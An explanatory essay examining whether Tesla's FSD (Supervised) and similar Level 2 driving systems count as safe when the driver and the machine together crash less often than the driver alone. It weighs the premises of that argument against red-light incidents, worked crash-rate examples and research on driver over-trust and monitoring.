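# Whether a supervised driving system can be unsafe when driver and machine together are safer than the driver alone

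## The argument and the systems it is about

A supervised driving system steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over at once. The best known is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Others include Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. Such systems sometimes make errors that would cause a crash if the driver didn't step in.

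Tesla has argued for a decade that its supervised driving system is safe because driver and machine together crash less often than the driver would alone. Critics point to cars that drove through red lights with the system engaged, and doubt that a machine that does this can count as safe. Both sides could have their facts right, so much of the dispute is about what "safe" applies to here and how strict a standard it sets.

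### What the machine does and what it leaves to the driver

FSD takes on more of the driving than most of its rivals. According to Tesla's *Article 39* (2026), a dossier of safety evidence for European regulators, it keeps to a lane, changes lanes, joins and leaves highways, responds to traffic lights, goes round roundabouts, turns at intersections and deals with pedestrians and cyclists. A neural network that Tesla trained to imitate good human driving chooses the path using images from eight cameras. BMW and Ford also have European approvals for driving with hands off the wheel, but only on motorways, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Systems confined to motorways seldom have to deal with the traffic lights that FSD meets all the time.

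The driver's share of the work is easy to underrate because on a good trip it involves no visible action. The driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on, supervises it, intervenes when necessary, and takes over the whole driving task immediately if the situation requires it. The driver is also responsible for what engineers call object and event detection and response, which means noticing and reacting to things like a child at the kerb or a light turning red. FSD does much of this in practice, but the driver remains responsible for it.

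To hold drivers to that duty, carmakers use driver monitoring, in which sensors such as a cabin camera judge whether the driver is attending and trigger warnings if not. In the version that RDW approved for Dutch roads in April 2026, the sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that the driver's hands are free to take the wheel, though they need not rest on it. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* (2026) summarizes the rule as "hands off, eyes on". If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car signals the driver to take over immediately and then slows to a stop. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses the use of the system.

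Automatic emergency braking, like a supervised driving system, can brake without the driver asking, but it steps in only briefly after a human lapse, whereas a supervised driving system works the controls itself and the human has to step in after a machine lapse. If emergency braking fails to activate, the driver is roughly where they would have been in a car without it. A supervised driving system that misreads a red light can carry the car into a junction where the same driver, steering by hand, would have stopped. Emergency braking is one of the active safety features, which act only in danger while the human drives. These features keep working when the driver switches FSD off, so the crashes they prevent should not be counted as a benefit of FSD.

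A driverless car, such as Tesla's Cybercab, has no human driver as backup. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A Cybercab's crash rate therefore closely reflects how well the machine drives. A car running FSD may crash far less often than the machine would on its own, because the driver can correct its mistakes, and the argument for supervised systems depends on this difference.

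### The SAE levels

The standard vocabulary comes from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International, which defines six levels. At Level 0 the car automates none of the driving on a sustained basis. At Level 1 it handles either steering or speed, as with adaptive cruise control. At Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises, so every supervised driving system is Level 2. At Level 3 the car drives itself but may ask the human to take over. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, places the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 you are driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

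The standard leaves emergency braking out of its levels because a momentary intervention does not change who is driving, but the simplified chart that SAE (2022) printed in its magazine lists it under Level 0. The levels apply to the feature that is running, not to the car, so one car can go from Level 0 to Level 2 and back within a minute.

An SAE level describes what the driver and the system are each meant to do, not how capable or safe the system is. In SAE's example, someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Tesla relies on the same distinction when it says that FSD is Level 2 because Tesla intends the driver to supervise it, however well it drives. Two equally capable systems could therefore have different levels. This makes the level a poor basis for arguing that a system is unsafe because it is "only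 Level 2", or for defending its safety on the grounds that Level 2 makes the driver responsible.

### The argument in three premises

The case for supervised driving systems, put as tightly as possible, is this:

1. The thing to judge is the pair: the supervised driving system and its human driver, taken together as one thing with one crash rate.
2. The pair crashes less than the human alone.
3. What crashes less than the human alone is not unsafe.

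Therefore the supervised driving system is not unsafe.

A driver and a machine together could be safer than the driver alone even if the machine drives too badly for anyone to let it drive unsupervised. As an invented example, suppose the driver alone would crash once in a million miles. Suppose the machine makes an error once in 5,000 miles that would cause a crash if uncorrected, which makes it 200 times worse than the driver. If the driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 such errors, and nothing else goes wrong, the pair crashes once in five million miles, which is five times better than the driver alone.

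Premise 2 is a factual claim that crash records and studies of drivers could in principle settle. Premise 3 sets a standard, and crash data can't show whether it is the right one. Premise 1 is about which object the word "safe" describes, and the argument depends on it more than it seems to. Premises 2 and 3 alone imply only that the pair is not unsafe. The conclusion about the system follows only if premise 1 means that judging the system is the same as judging the pair. Someone could accept that the pair is worth judging and still want to judge the machine separately.

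### Who makes the argument

Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have both made this argument. In an early version, *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) wrote that the company was releasing Autopilot, its older supervised system, because "when used correctly" it was already significantly safer than "a person driving by themselves". He said that delaying it for fear of bad press or lawsuits would be "morally reprehensible". Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) repeats the point in nearly the same terms, calls it "morally indefensible" to withhold such systems from more buyers, and attributes the crashes in a critical newspaper report to misuse by drivers. Both texts go further than the conclusion above by claiming that it would be wrong to keep the system off the road.

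The fullest statement of premise 1 is in Tesla's European dossier. Gazzetta.gr's *Tesla* (2026) reports that the company filed it with the Dutch authority in April 2026 and made it public around the start of September. In the dossier, Tesla describes how the system carries out manoeuvres as one of several pillars of its safety, alongside driver monitoring, limits that depend on the driving context, driver education and on-screen warnings. The company writes that these together make driving with FSD safer than manual driving "even when individual performance metrics may not reflect perfection", and cites lower collision rates than in manually driven Teslas as support. It calls evaluating FSD solely on how it carries out manoeuvres "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design".

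This is a reasonable claim about a Level 2 system, which is designed to include a human driver. But one of Tesla's requests in the same dossier fits it badly. The company asked European regulators to let FSD begin a manoeuvre even when the monitoring has just found the driver inattentive. Tesla argues that this seldom happens, citing North American data in which a monitoring warning came in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes begun just after the driver had needed a reminder to pay attention.

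Regulators also consider the driver and the system together. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* (2026) bases its judgement partly on "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver", and concludes that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. This does not establish premise 2, which compares a driver using the system with an unassisted driver. The approval may soon extend further, as the *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, notes that EU member states may vote on the system on December 15, 2026, under its new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

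Many of these statements include a qualifier. Musk wrote "when used correctly", and RDW said that using the system correctly benefits road safety. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) specifically challenges RDW's statement, with good reason. Read strictly, the statement applies only to attentive drivers, so it would remain true even if most drivers were careless and the roads became more dangerous. Premise 2 needs a stronger claim about the drivers who actually buy the cars.

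The technology writer Brad Templeton, who owns a Tesla, stated that stronger claim on the company's behalf in *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot* (2020). In his reconstruction, some people misuse Autopilot, stop looking at the road and have bad accidents, but the system makes responsible users safer, and "the result is a net win". Templeton doubted that there was a net win, but his version of the argument is better than Musk's because it counts the careless drivers and claims that the benefit to careful drivers outweighs the harm from careless ones.

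### The red light

The simple objection to all this is that a machine that would run a red light unless someone stopped it is unsafe. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas, shows that such cases occur. It covers 58 reported incidents, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of the six caused injuries. Other reports describe cars turning into oncoming lanes or trying to enter a road the wrong way despite the signs.

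If a person drove like this, and pulled out into cross traffic on red unless a passenger grabbed the wheel, nobody would call that person a safe driver just because the passenger reacted quickly. If the two of them never crashed, the credit would go to the passenger, and it would still be sensible to take away the driver's licence.

In at least some of the reported incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely at a red light and then gone ahead while the light was still red. A driver stopped at a red light has little reason to be ready to intervene. NHTSA is therefore asking whether unexpected actions by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision", that is, whether they come too suddenly for a driver to correct. Tesla responds that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).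 Those warnings bear on who is at fault, but they don't make it any easier for the driver to intervene.

A defender of the argument can answer that human drivers run red lights too, and that the reason for the error makes no difference to the people killed. JURIST's *Machine Driver Vs. Human Driver in Possible FTC Action Against Tesla*, a 2021 commentary by the law professor William Widen, gives the example of a machine that misses a stop sign because of graffiti that would have fooled no human, while human drivers miss stop signs because they are texting. If texting causes ten deaths for every one caused by the graffiti, we might well consider the machine safer in this respect, however stupid its mistake. Widen was comparing an unsupervised machine with an average driver, so the example supports premise 3 but does not bear on premise 1.

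The red-light case therefore challenges the argument in two ways. It suggests that the machine's own conduct matters, however safe the driver and machine are together, and that some errors may make a system unsafe even if its overall record is good. NHTSA seems to take the machine's conduct seriously. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it told Tesla that it would assess both FSD's ability to respond correctly to signals and the warnings FSD gives the driver.

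The next section examines premise 1, whichNeeds a decision on whether "safe" describes the machine, the pair or the decision to sell it. The three sections after that test premise 2 by examining whether drivers catch the machine's errors. They cover over-trust and under-use, studies of supervising drivers, and crash figures. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman calls effective intervention the key to Level 2 safety, but "easier said than done". The sections on the choice of baseline and on people left worse off even though total harm falls test premise 3. Koopman and Widen (2024) reject that premise in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, arguing that "safe enough" must go far beyond "safer than a human driver". The sections on responsibility and on regulators and courts cover what happens when supervision fails.

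## What is being called safe: the machine, the pair or the decision to sell it

Premise 1 makes the pair the thing to judge. But someone who calls FSD unsafe may be talking about any of four things:

- the machine without its human, which is unsafe if it would crash too often with nobody supervising it
- the pair, which is unsafe if human and machine together crash too often
- one behaviour of the machine, such as running red lights, which is unsafe if it exposes people to a danger they shouldn't have to accept, however good the rest of the driving is
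- the act of putting the system into the hands of the public, which is unsafe if the maker should have foreseen that its actual customers would do too much harm with it

People ordinarily use "safe" to describe the machine, the driver and machine together, or the decision to sell the system, and the same car can be safe in one sense but not another. Much of the disagreement about FSD comes from people answering a question about the machine with a fact about the pair, or the reverse.

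Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page on the company's website, tells customers that FSD doesn't replace them as the driver, but also that it "keeps you safer with 7x fewer major and minor collisions". That figure describes the pair, because it comes from cars with a driver supervising, but a customer could easily credit it to the machine alone.

A single behaviour can be unsafe even when the driver and machine together have a good record. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that a car with an acceptable overall crash rate can still be recalled over one specific malfunction, and that FSD already has been. Apart from the law, it makes sense to look at behaviours separately because the maker can change how the machine acts at red lights but has much less control over its customers. Some harms also never appear in a crash rate. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) asks how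 much weight a design team should give to blocking a fire truck. The car that blocks it hasn't crashed, and the person harmed may be in a burning building several streets away. Koopman calls a limit that guards against such harms a "safety constraint", which the system must meet as well as keeping its total risk low.

Whether it is safe to sell the system depends on who will supervise it. In its European dossier, Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove nearly a million miles in Europe with FSD, without any collision that it attributes to FSD's performance. Those cars had trained drivers, and a tired commuter with a phone within reach would form a different pair with the same machine. The decision to sell also has to take account of the alternatives, since Tesla could offer the same car with emergency braking and no FSD, or with stricter driver monitoring. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe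 Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman criticizes the industry for going straight from fewer severe crashes to "safe enough for public deployment". He was writing about driverless cars, but Musk makes the same inference when he claims that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay Autopilot.

### The pair's crash rate

The case for judging the pair is still strong. A pedestrian's safety depends on what the car does after both driver and machine have had a chance to act, not on which of them braked. Koopman, a critic of Tesla's statistics, also reasons this way. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treat a test car and its human supervisor as one system. Part of that system's failure rate is how often the machine fails multiplied by how often the supervisor fails to deal with those failures. They were writing about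 prototypes with safety drivers, but suggested that a similar approach could work for production cars.

The product doesn't cover every crash. For a supervised driving system, one other kind needs a term of its own:

*pair's crash rate = (machine's rate of dangerous errors × miss rate) + crashes the human adds*

A dangerous error here is one that would cause a crash if nobody corrected it, so the machine's rate of dangerous errors is also the rate at which it would crash alone. The miss rate is the share of those errors that the human fails to correct in time. The last term covers crashes the human causes by wrongly overriding a machine that was driving safely, or by mistaking the machine's state, for instance letting go of the wheel in the belief that the system was on. The formula leaves out crashes that neither could have prevented, as when a truck runs into the back of a stationary car.

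Suppose a human driving alone crashes once per 500,000 miles and the machine alone would crash once per 5,000. If the human supervises the machine, misses one in 200 of its errors and adds no crashes, the pair crashes once per million miles. The pair is then twice as safe as the human alone, even though the machine alone would crash 100 times as often as the human.

This result is fragile. Per million miles, the human alone has 2 crashes, the machine alone 200 and the pair 1. If the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, the pair also has 2 crashes and the benefit is gone. At 2% the pair is twice as dangerous as the human alone. With the miss rate back at 0.5%, a single extra crash per million miles from wrong overrides would also cancel the benefit. In general, the pair beats the human only if

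*miss rate < (human's crash rate − crashes the human adds) ÷ machine's rate of dangerous errors*

Whether a human is a good enough safeguard depends on how often the machine fails. Templeton (2018), in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, puts ordinary driving at about one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles. He also gives the rate at which prototype cars needed real help from their safety drivers: reportedly every 13 miles at Uber, and every 80,000 miles at Google's project, now Waymo. If each of those interventions prevented a crash, which surely overstates the danger, Uber's safety drivers could have missed only about one error in 38,000 before the pair became worse than an ordinary driver, while Google's could have missed one in six. The miss rate also changes as the machine improves, because people find it harder to keep watching a machine that seldom fails.

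The miss rate is also an average over very different kinds of error. Suppose that 190 of the machine's 200 dangerous errors per million miles are slow drifts out of the lane, of which the driver misses one in 1,000. The other 10 are sudden starts at red lights, of which the driver misses one in 10. The pair then has 1.19 crashes per million miles, still well below the 2 for the driver alone, but starts at red lights cause 1.0 of the 1.19. Anyone who looked only at the total would overlook this obvious thing to fix. Koopman and Osyk allow for this by requiring both an alert supervisor who can manage failures and a machine whose "failure profile" is compatible with effective human supervision.

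A more general defence of premise 1 comes from outside driving. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responds to a test whose designers judged AI models unsafe as laboratory assistants because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that the researcher and the AI should be assessed together. If the researcher notices 80% of hazards, the AI notices 70%, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), whereas the researcher alone misses 20%. Radpour concedes that the gain shrinks or disappears if people defer uncritically to the AI.

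A more important difference is that a supervised driving system does the work itself, while Radpour's assistant is an extra check on work that the human still does. If the assistant fails to notice a hazard, the researcher is no worse off than without it, provided they haven't relaxed. Emergency braking is also an extra check. A supervised driving system, however, can create hazards, such as by setting off into cross traffic where the human would have waited. Even a mediocre extra check helps an attentive researcher, but a mediocre driving system needs a very alert human just to match the safety of that human driving alone. Radpour is right that joint performance determines the risk, but it would be a mistake to carry the optimism about imperfect machines over to driving.

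### When the human overrides the machine

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The car had gone straight on at a junction where the residential street ends and through traffic has to turn right. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, released preliminary findings on July 15. According to its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

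Fortune (2026) reported that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went further, saying in its summary that, according to the NTSB, the driver caused the crash, not FSD. The NTSB hasn't said that, and its page describes the information as preliminary and the probable cause as still under investigation. When the investigation opened, Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* reported that a final report would take 12 to 24 months. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

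If the final report attributes the crash to the override, the crash belongs in the last term of the formula and not in the product, since the driver didn't fail to correct a machine error. It still counts against the pair. A company that wants credit for the errors its customers correct also has to accept the crashes they cause by overriding, because both are part of what the pair does. Tesla partly does this in its dossier, where it counts a collision as an FSD collision if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, even if the driver had taken over before impact.

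A crash like this may not make the pair worse than the human alone, because people also floor the accelerator by mistake in cars with no automation, and those crashes are already in the human's own rate. An override adds to the risk of using the system only if the driver would not have done the same thing when driving by hand. The Next Web reports that the driver in the Katy case told police he had passed out, but that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". If he passed out with his foot on the pedal, something similar could have happened in any car, whereas if he pressed it out of impatience with the system's cautious driving, the pairing contributed to the crash. The searches alone don't establish which happened.

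Finding FSD not at fault in the Katy crash would not show that it handles red lights safely. NHTSA's separate evaluation of FSD's traffic violations was still open when Electrek reported on the crash.

### The learner driver

A learner with an instructor is a familiar case of a good driver supervising a poor one. Many instructors' cars have a second brake pedal, and Templeton compares the safety driver in a prototype car to a driving instructor. Nobody concludes from a lesson without a crash that the learner could have driven home alone, or that the learner deserves the credit for avoiding one. Licensing rules usually let the learner drive only with a supervisor, so they approve the pair but not the learner alone. The driver imagined earlier, who pulls out on red unless a passenger grabs the wheel, should lose a full licence but might reasonably keep a learner's permit.

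The comparison is imperfect, because an ordinary driving lesson is probably more dangerous than the instructor driving alone. We accept the extra risk because learners have to practise on real roads at some point. Templeton defends testing prototypes in a similar way, and adds that one teenager's lessons improve only that teenager, whereas what engineers learn from one car improves the whole fleet. That may be a good reason to test prototypes, but it differs from Tesla's argument because it accepts risk now for a later benefit, and it could apply even if the pair crashed more than the human alone.

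A supervised driving system is more like a learner who has excellent eyesight and never gets tired or looks at a phone, but occasionally sets off at a red light. With an alert instructor, this learner might crash less than the instructor would alone. It would then be fair to call the lessons safe, and even to recommend them as a way to travel, but an examiner would still fail the learner. If the instructor took the clean record as a reason to stop watching, there would soon be a crash.

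Premise 1 therefore holds if the question is how much danger a supervised car brings to the street. The pair is then the right thing to judge, and "FSD is not unsafe" means only that using it with the supervision people actually give it is not unsafe. It doesn't follow that the machine could drive unsupervised or that the way it handles red lights is acceptable. The pair's record is an important part of the case for selling the system, but a maker who could cheaply make the pair safer and doesn't may be acting wrongly, even if the pair is already safer than the human alone.

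### Dividing the credit

Measuring how much the machine contributes to the pair's safety requires three crash rates: the human alone, the machine alone and both together. In the worked example, these are 2, 200 and 1 crashes per million miles. Adding the machine to the human therefore prevents one crash per million miles, while adding the human to the machine prevents 199.

A driver deciding whether to switch the system on should care about the one crash it would prevent, while a company thinking of removing the driver or relaxing the monitoring should care about the 199.

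The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for splitting credit within a team, averages what each member adds over all the orders in which the team could form. Here it would need a crash rate for a car with neither human nor machine in control, which makes little sense, but that rate cancels out of the difference between the two shares. The human's share of the crashes avoided exceeds the machine's by 198 per million miles, the difference between their crash rates when each drives alone. Even without this rule, crediting the machine with the whole improvement would be wrong, because the improvement also depends on the human. The machine alone would crash 200 times per million miles, compared with 2 for the human alone.

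For real cars, there are collision figures for the human alone and for the human and machine together. Tesla reports that on the main streets of North American towns in 2025, its cars had 0.76 major collisions per million miles when people drove them by hand with active safety features, and 0.38 with FSD. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. Tesla cautions that the figures are observational, since drivers choose when to use FSD and may choose easier conditions. Comparing FSD on with FSD off is still the right way to measure what the machine adds to the human, as Koopman also argues. It can't show how much the human adds to the machine, because there is no figure for the machine alone.

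### Why the machine alone is hard to observe

When the machine makes a dangerous error, the human usually steps in and prevents the crash that might have followed. Anyone who wants the machine's own crash rate therefore has to estimate it from something other than recorded crashes.

One substitute is to count interventions. Between June and November 2025, drivers trained by Tesla took FSD repeatedly along fixed routes in six European cities. They intervened at 846 of 34,024 traffic lights (about one in 40), 191 of 2,707 stop signs (one in 14) and about one in 300 crosswalks. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events, but that result describes the driver and the software together. The interventions help assess individual behaviours, and they suggest that the software of that time still needed a good deal of help with stop signs. They don't give a crash rate for the machine, because Tesla chose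 routes with many difficult junctions and the drivers stepped in to prevent traffic offences as well as danger. An offence such as rolling through a stop sign at an empty crossing usually doesn't cause a crash.

Such counts are easy to misread. A comment under the blog post *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) quotes the writer Will Lockett, who used FSD owners' reports of one "critical" disengagement per 1,996 miles. Lockett compared this with one crash per 375,000 miles for the average American and concluded that FSD crashes 187 times as often as human drivers. But a critical disengagement means only that a driver thought something serious was about to happen. Some drivers were probably wrong, and the count leaves out errors that no driver noticed. Even if 187 were correct for the machine, the pair would still be safer than the average driver if owners missed fewer than one error in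 187 and added no crashes of their own.

In another method, which Templeton calls shadow driving, a human drives while the car records its sensor data. Engineers then feed the recordings to the software and look for places where it would have acted differently from the human. This works only up to the first real disagreement, because if the software would have turned left where the human went straight, there is no recording of what lay to the left. A simulator can fill the gap, but Templeton judged in 2018 that simulated camera images were often too unlike the real world.

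Driverless taxis come closest to showing how safe the machine is alone, but even their crash figures may include the effect of a human supervisor. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* quotes an estimate by the journalist Fred Lambert that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, all with a safety monitor who could stop the car. That record also reflects a machine and a human together, though the human had fewer controls than an ordinary driver. The few Cybercabs in service carry no driver, but their record is still short. Waymo has a much longer driverless record, but for a different machine, and Koopman warns that the human supervisor in a Tesla complicates any comparison between the two companies.

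Crash records don't reveal the driver's miss rate either, unless the machine's own error rate is known. A pair that crashes once per million miles might consist of a machine that makes 200 dangerous errors in that distance and a driver who misses 0.5% of them, or a machine that makes 10 and a driver who misses 10%. If the drivers stopped watching altogether, crashes would rise 200-fold with the first machine and tenfold with the second.

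## How over-trust and under-use change the risk

The miss rate belongs to a particular driver after a particular number of uneventful miles, not to the machine alone, and it depends partly on what those miles have led the driver to expect. If two owners have the same software, but one watches the road while the other answers email, the second could crash a hundred times as often as the first. An owner can also drift from watching the road to answering email over a few months without any change to the software. An owner who never switches the system on gets no benefit from it. Premise 2, that driver and machine together crash less than the driver alone, therefore depends on people's habits as much as on engineering.

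### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Researchers who studied pilots and factory operators had terms for over-trust and under-use long before Tesla sold Autopilot. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley define *use* as voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that the person fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which tends to leave the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

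Over-trust in a supervised driving system is misuse, and under-use is disuse. Misuse needn't involve bad behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe people who "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" about a system. In one of their examples of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In an example of disuse, operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

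Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. They also want trust to be specific, meaning it follows the abilities of particular functions. If someone trusts FSD equally on an empty motorway and at a complicated junction, their trust isn't specific, even if its average level is about right.

Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee that a driver will supervise the machine well. Suppose a machine makes one dangerous error per 50,000 miles, which at an average of 30 mph is one per 100,000 minutes of driving. A driver who knows this also knows that the next minute will almost certainly be fine, whether or not anyone watches. But a driver who never watched for that reason would crash once per 50,000 miles, far more often than an ordinary person driving by hand.

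Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, define over-trust moment by moment, as trusting the system in a situation it can't handle. On this definition, nobody can directly observe over-trust as it happens, because the driver doesn't know which situations the system can't handle and the car can't measure the driver's trust. They discuss a fatal American crash in 2016 in which the driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the previous 37 minutes. That had caused no trouble until a white truck crossed the highway in front of the car.

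### The job that automation leaves to the driver

The classic explanation of why people are bad at supervising automation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper mainly about process plants. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to replace them with automation, but still leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

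People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and the operator has to step in just when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it.

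Drivers have one advantage over plant operators, because they can see that a light is red by looking up, but they have less time to respond. Bainbridge thought that people could handle a failure if the process could wait several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the process. Most driving errors unfold within seconds. Koopman writes that a supervisor who has mentally tuned out can take tens of seconds to regain awareness, while a trip that was going fine can turn fatal in a few seconds.

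The obvious remedies have problems. One old method of keeping operators attentive was to make them write a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, early Autopilot cars checked for force on the steering wheel, which a driver could supply with a weight. Designers could also make the machine fail on purpose now and then to keep the human alert, but Bainbridge calls this a mistake because the operator will stop trusting the system. Under-use would then replace over-trust. Training may help, and Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most of it, since their operators get so little practice. Liu and Hiraoka propose a separate licence for people who use driving automation.

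Some critics think the problem lies in the definition of Level 2 itself. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) calls it a "final, fatal flaw" that the driver must decide when the automation is appropriate, since a driver is unlikely to know. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this is a charge of abuse against the industry. The charge seems too strong if applied to every Level 2 system, because a driver can easily tell when lane-keeping on a motorway is appropriate. It is more convincing for a system that drives almost everywhere and fails in ways its owner can't predict.

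### The valley of degraded supervision

The driver's miss rate probably won't stay constant as the machine improves. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* reports that NASA researchers studying highly automated cockpits found that the more foolproof the automation became, the harder it was for a supervisor to monitor. Koopman gives a hypothetical example for cars. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will either be ready to brake at every one or stop using the feature. If the car has stopped at 999 in a row, it is hard to believe that any driver will be ready to brake at the thousandth.

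In their safety argument for test cars, Koopman and Osyk describe how the supervisor's role changes as the machine fails less often. At first, the machine would veer off the road every few seconds, and nobody would take it onto a public street. A somewhat better machine fails often enough that the supervisor expects trouble, and the main risks are a clumsy response and eventual fatigue. A machine that fails only occasionally is in the "valley of degraded supervision", where it fails too often to drive alone but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. Beyond the valley, failures are so rare, and the machine so good at detecting them and warning in time, that even a fairly disengaged driver can cope. In the last stage, the machine is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong.

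The worked example from the previous section can also illustrate the valley. The numbers are still invented, and the human alone crashes once per 500,000 miles.

| Machine's dangerous errors | Share the driver misses | Pair's crashes | Miss rate at which the pair only equals the human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 5,000 miles | 0.5% | 1 per million miles | 1% |
| 1 per 50,000 miles | 15% | 1 per 333,000 miles | 10% |
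| 1 per 500,000 miles | 50% | 1 per million miles | 100% |

At first the machine makes many errors, but the driver misses only 0.5% of them, and the pair crashes once per million miles, half as often as the driver alone. Then engineers cut the machine's error rate tenfold. The driver relaxes and now misses 15% of the errors, so the pair crashes three times per million miles, more often than the driver alone. After another tenfold improvement, the driver misses half of the errors, but the machine makes so few that the pair is back to one crash per million miles.

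As the machine improves, the pair gets worse whenever the human's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. The human can't miss more than 100% of the errors, so the pair must eventually get safer if the machine keeps improving. Once the machine alone is as safe as the human alone, the pair is at least as safe too, even if the human misses every error, provided the human adds no crashes by interfering.

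During this process, an engineering team's software could make a tenth as many dangerous errors as it did a year earlier while the street becomes more dangerous. The natural response to better software is to relax supervision, which Koopman has warned test programmes against. Supervision has to become stricter as the machine improves from poor to fairly good, and can be relaxed only when the machine is nearly as safe as a human driver on its own.

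But the valley need not make the pair less safe than the human alone. Koopman and Osyk's curves were also hypothetical, and only the one with poorer supervision dipped below the safety of an ordinary driver. Good driver monitoring might cut the share of errors that the driver in the middle row misses from 15% to 2%, and the pair would then crash once per 2.5 million miles, less often than in either of the other rows.

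Interviews with Tesla owners suggest that drivers supervised the worse of two systems better. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Autopilot users in 2022, most of whom also had an early test version of FSD. Drivers described growing complacent with Autopilot, the more mature system. Some let their minds wander, hung weights on the wheel or slept. They found the test version of FSD stressful because they had to be ready for it to do something dangerous at any time. The comparison has weaknesses, though. Autopilot was for highways, where there is less to watch, and the interviewees had used it for 27 months on average, against eight for the FSD test. Tesla had also chosen the testers partly for their high safety scores. FSD has improved greatly since then, and Electrek argues that this has made complacency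 much worse, though that is a journalist's judgement and not a measurement.

A driver can supervise the same car well for one task and poorly for another. Koopman expects drivers to learn how far to trust each feature separately, so someone whose car often has trouble with stop signs will stay ready at them but no longer check the traffic lights it has always handled well. Koopman also suggests that a car that stops by itself at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that never does, because the driver of the second car always knows that stopping is their job.

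### A few careless miles

So far every driver has had the same miss rate. Real owners differ, and one owner may be careful in the morning and careless on the way home. Take the machine that makes one dangerous error per 50,000 miles, or 20 per million, and suppose that over 95% of the miles the driver misses only 0.5% of them. Over the other 5% of miles the driver over-trusts the system and misses half. These numbers are also invented. The careful miles then bring 0.1 crashes per million and the over-trusting miles 10 per million, so the average is:

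*(0.95 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 10) = 0.595 crashes per million miles*

That is one crash per 1.7 million miles, less than a third of the rate for the driver alone. But when the driver over-trusts the system, there is one crash per 100,000 miles, five times the rate for the driver alone, and those miles account for 84% of all crashes.

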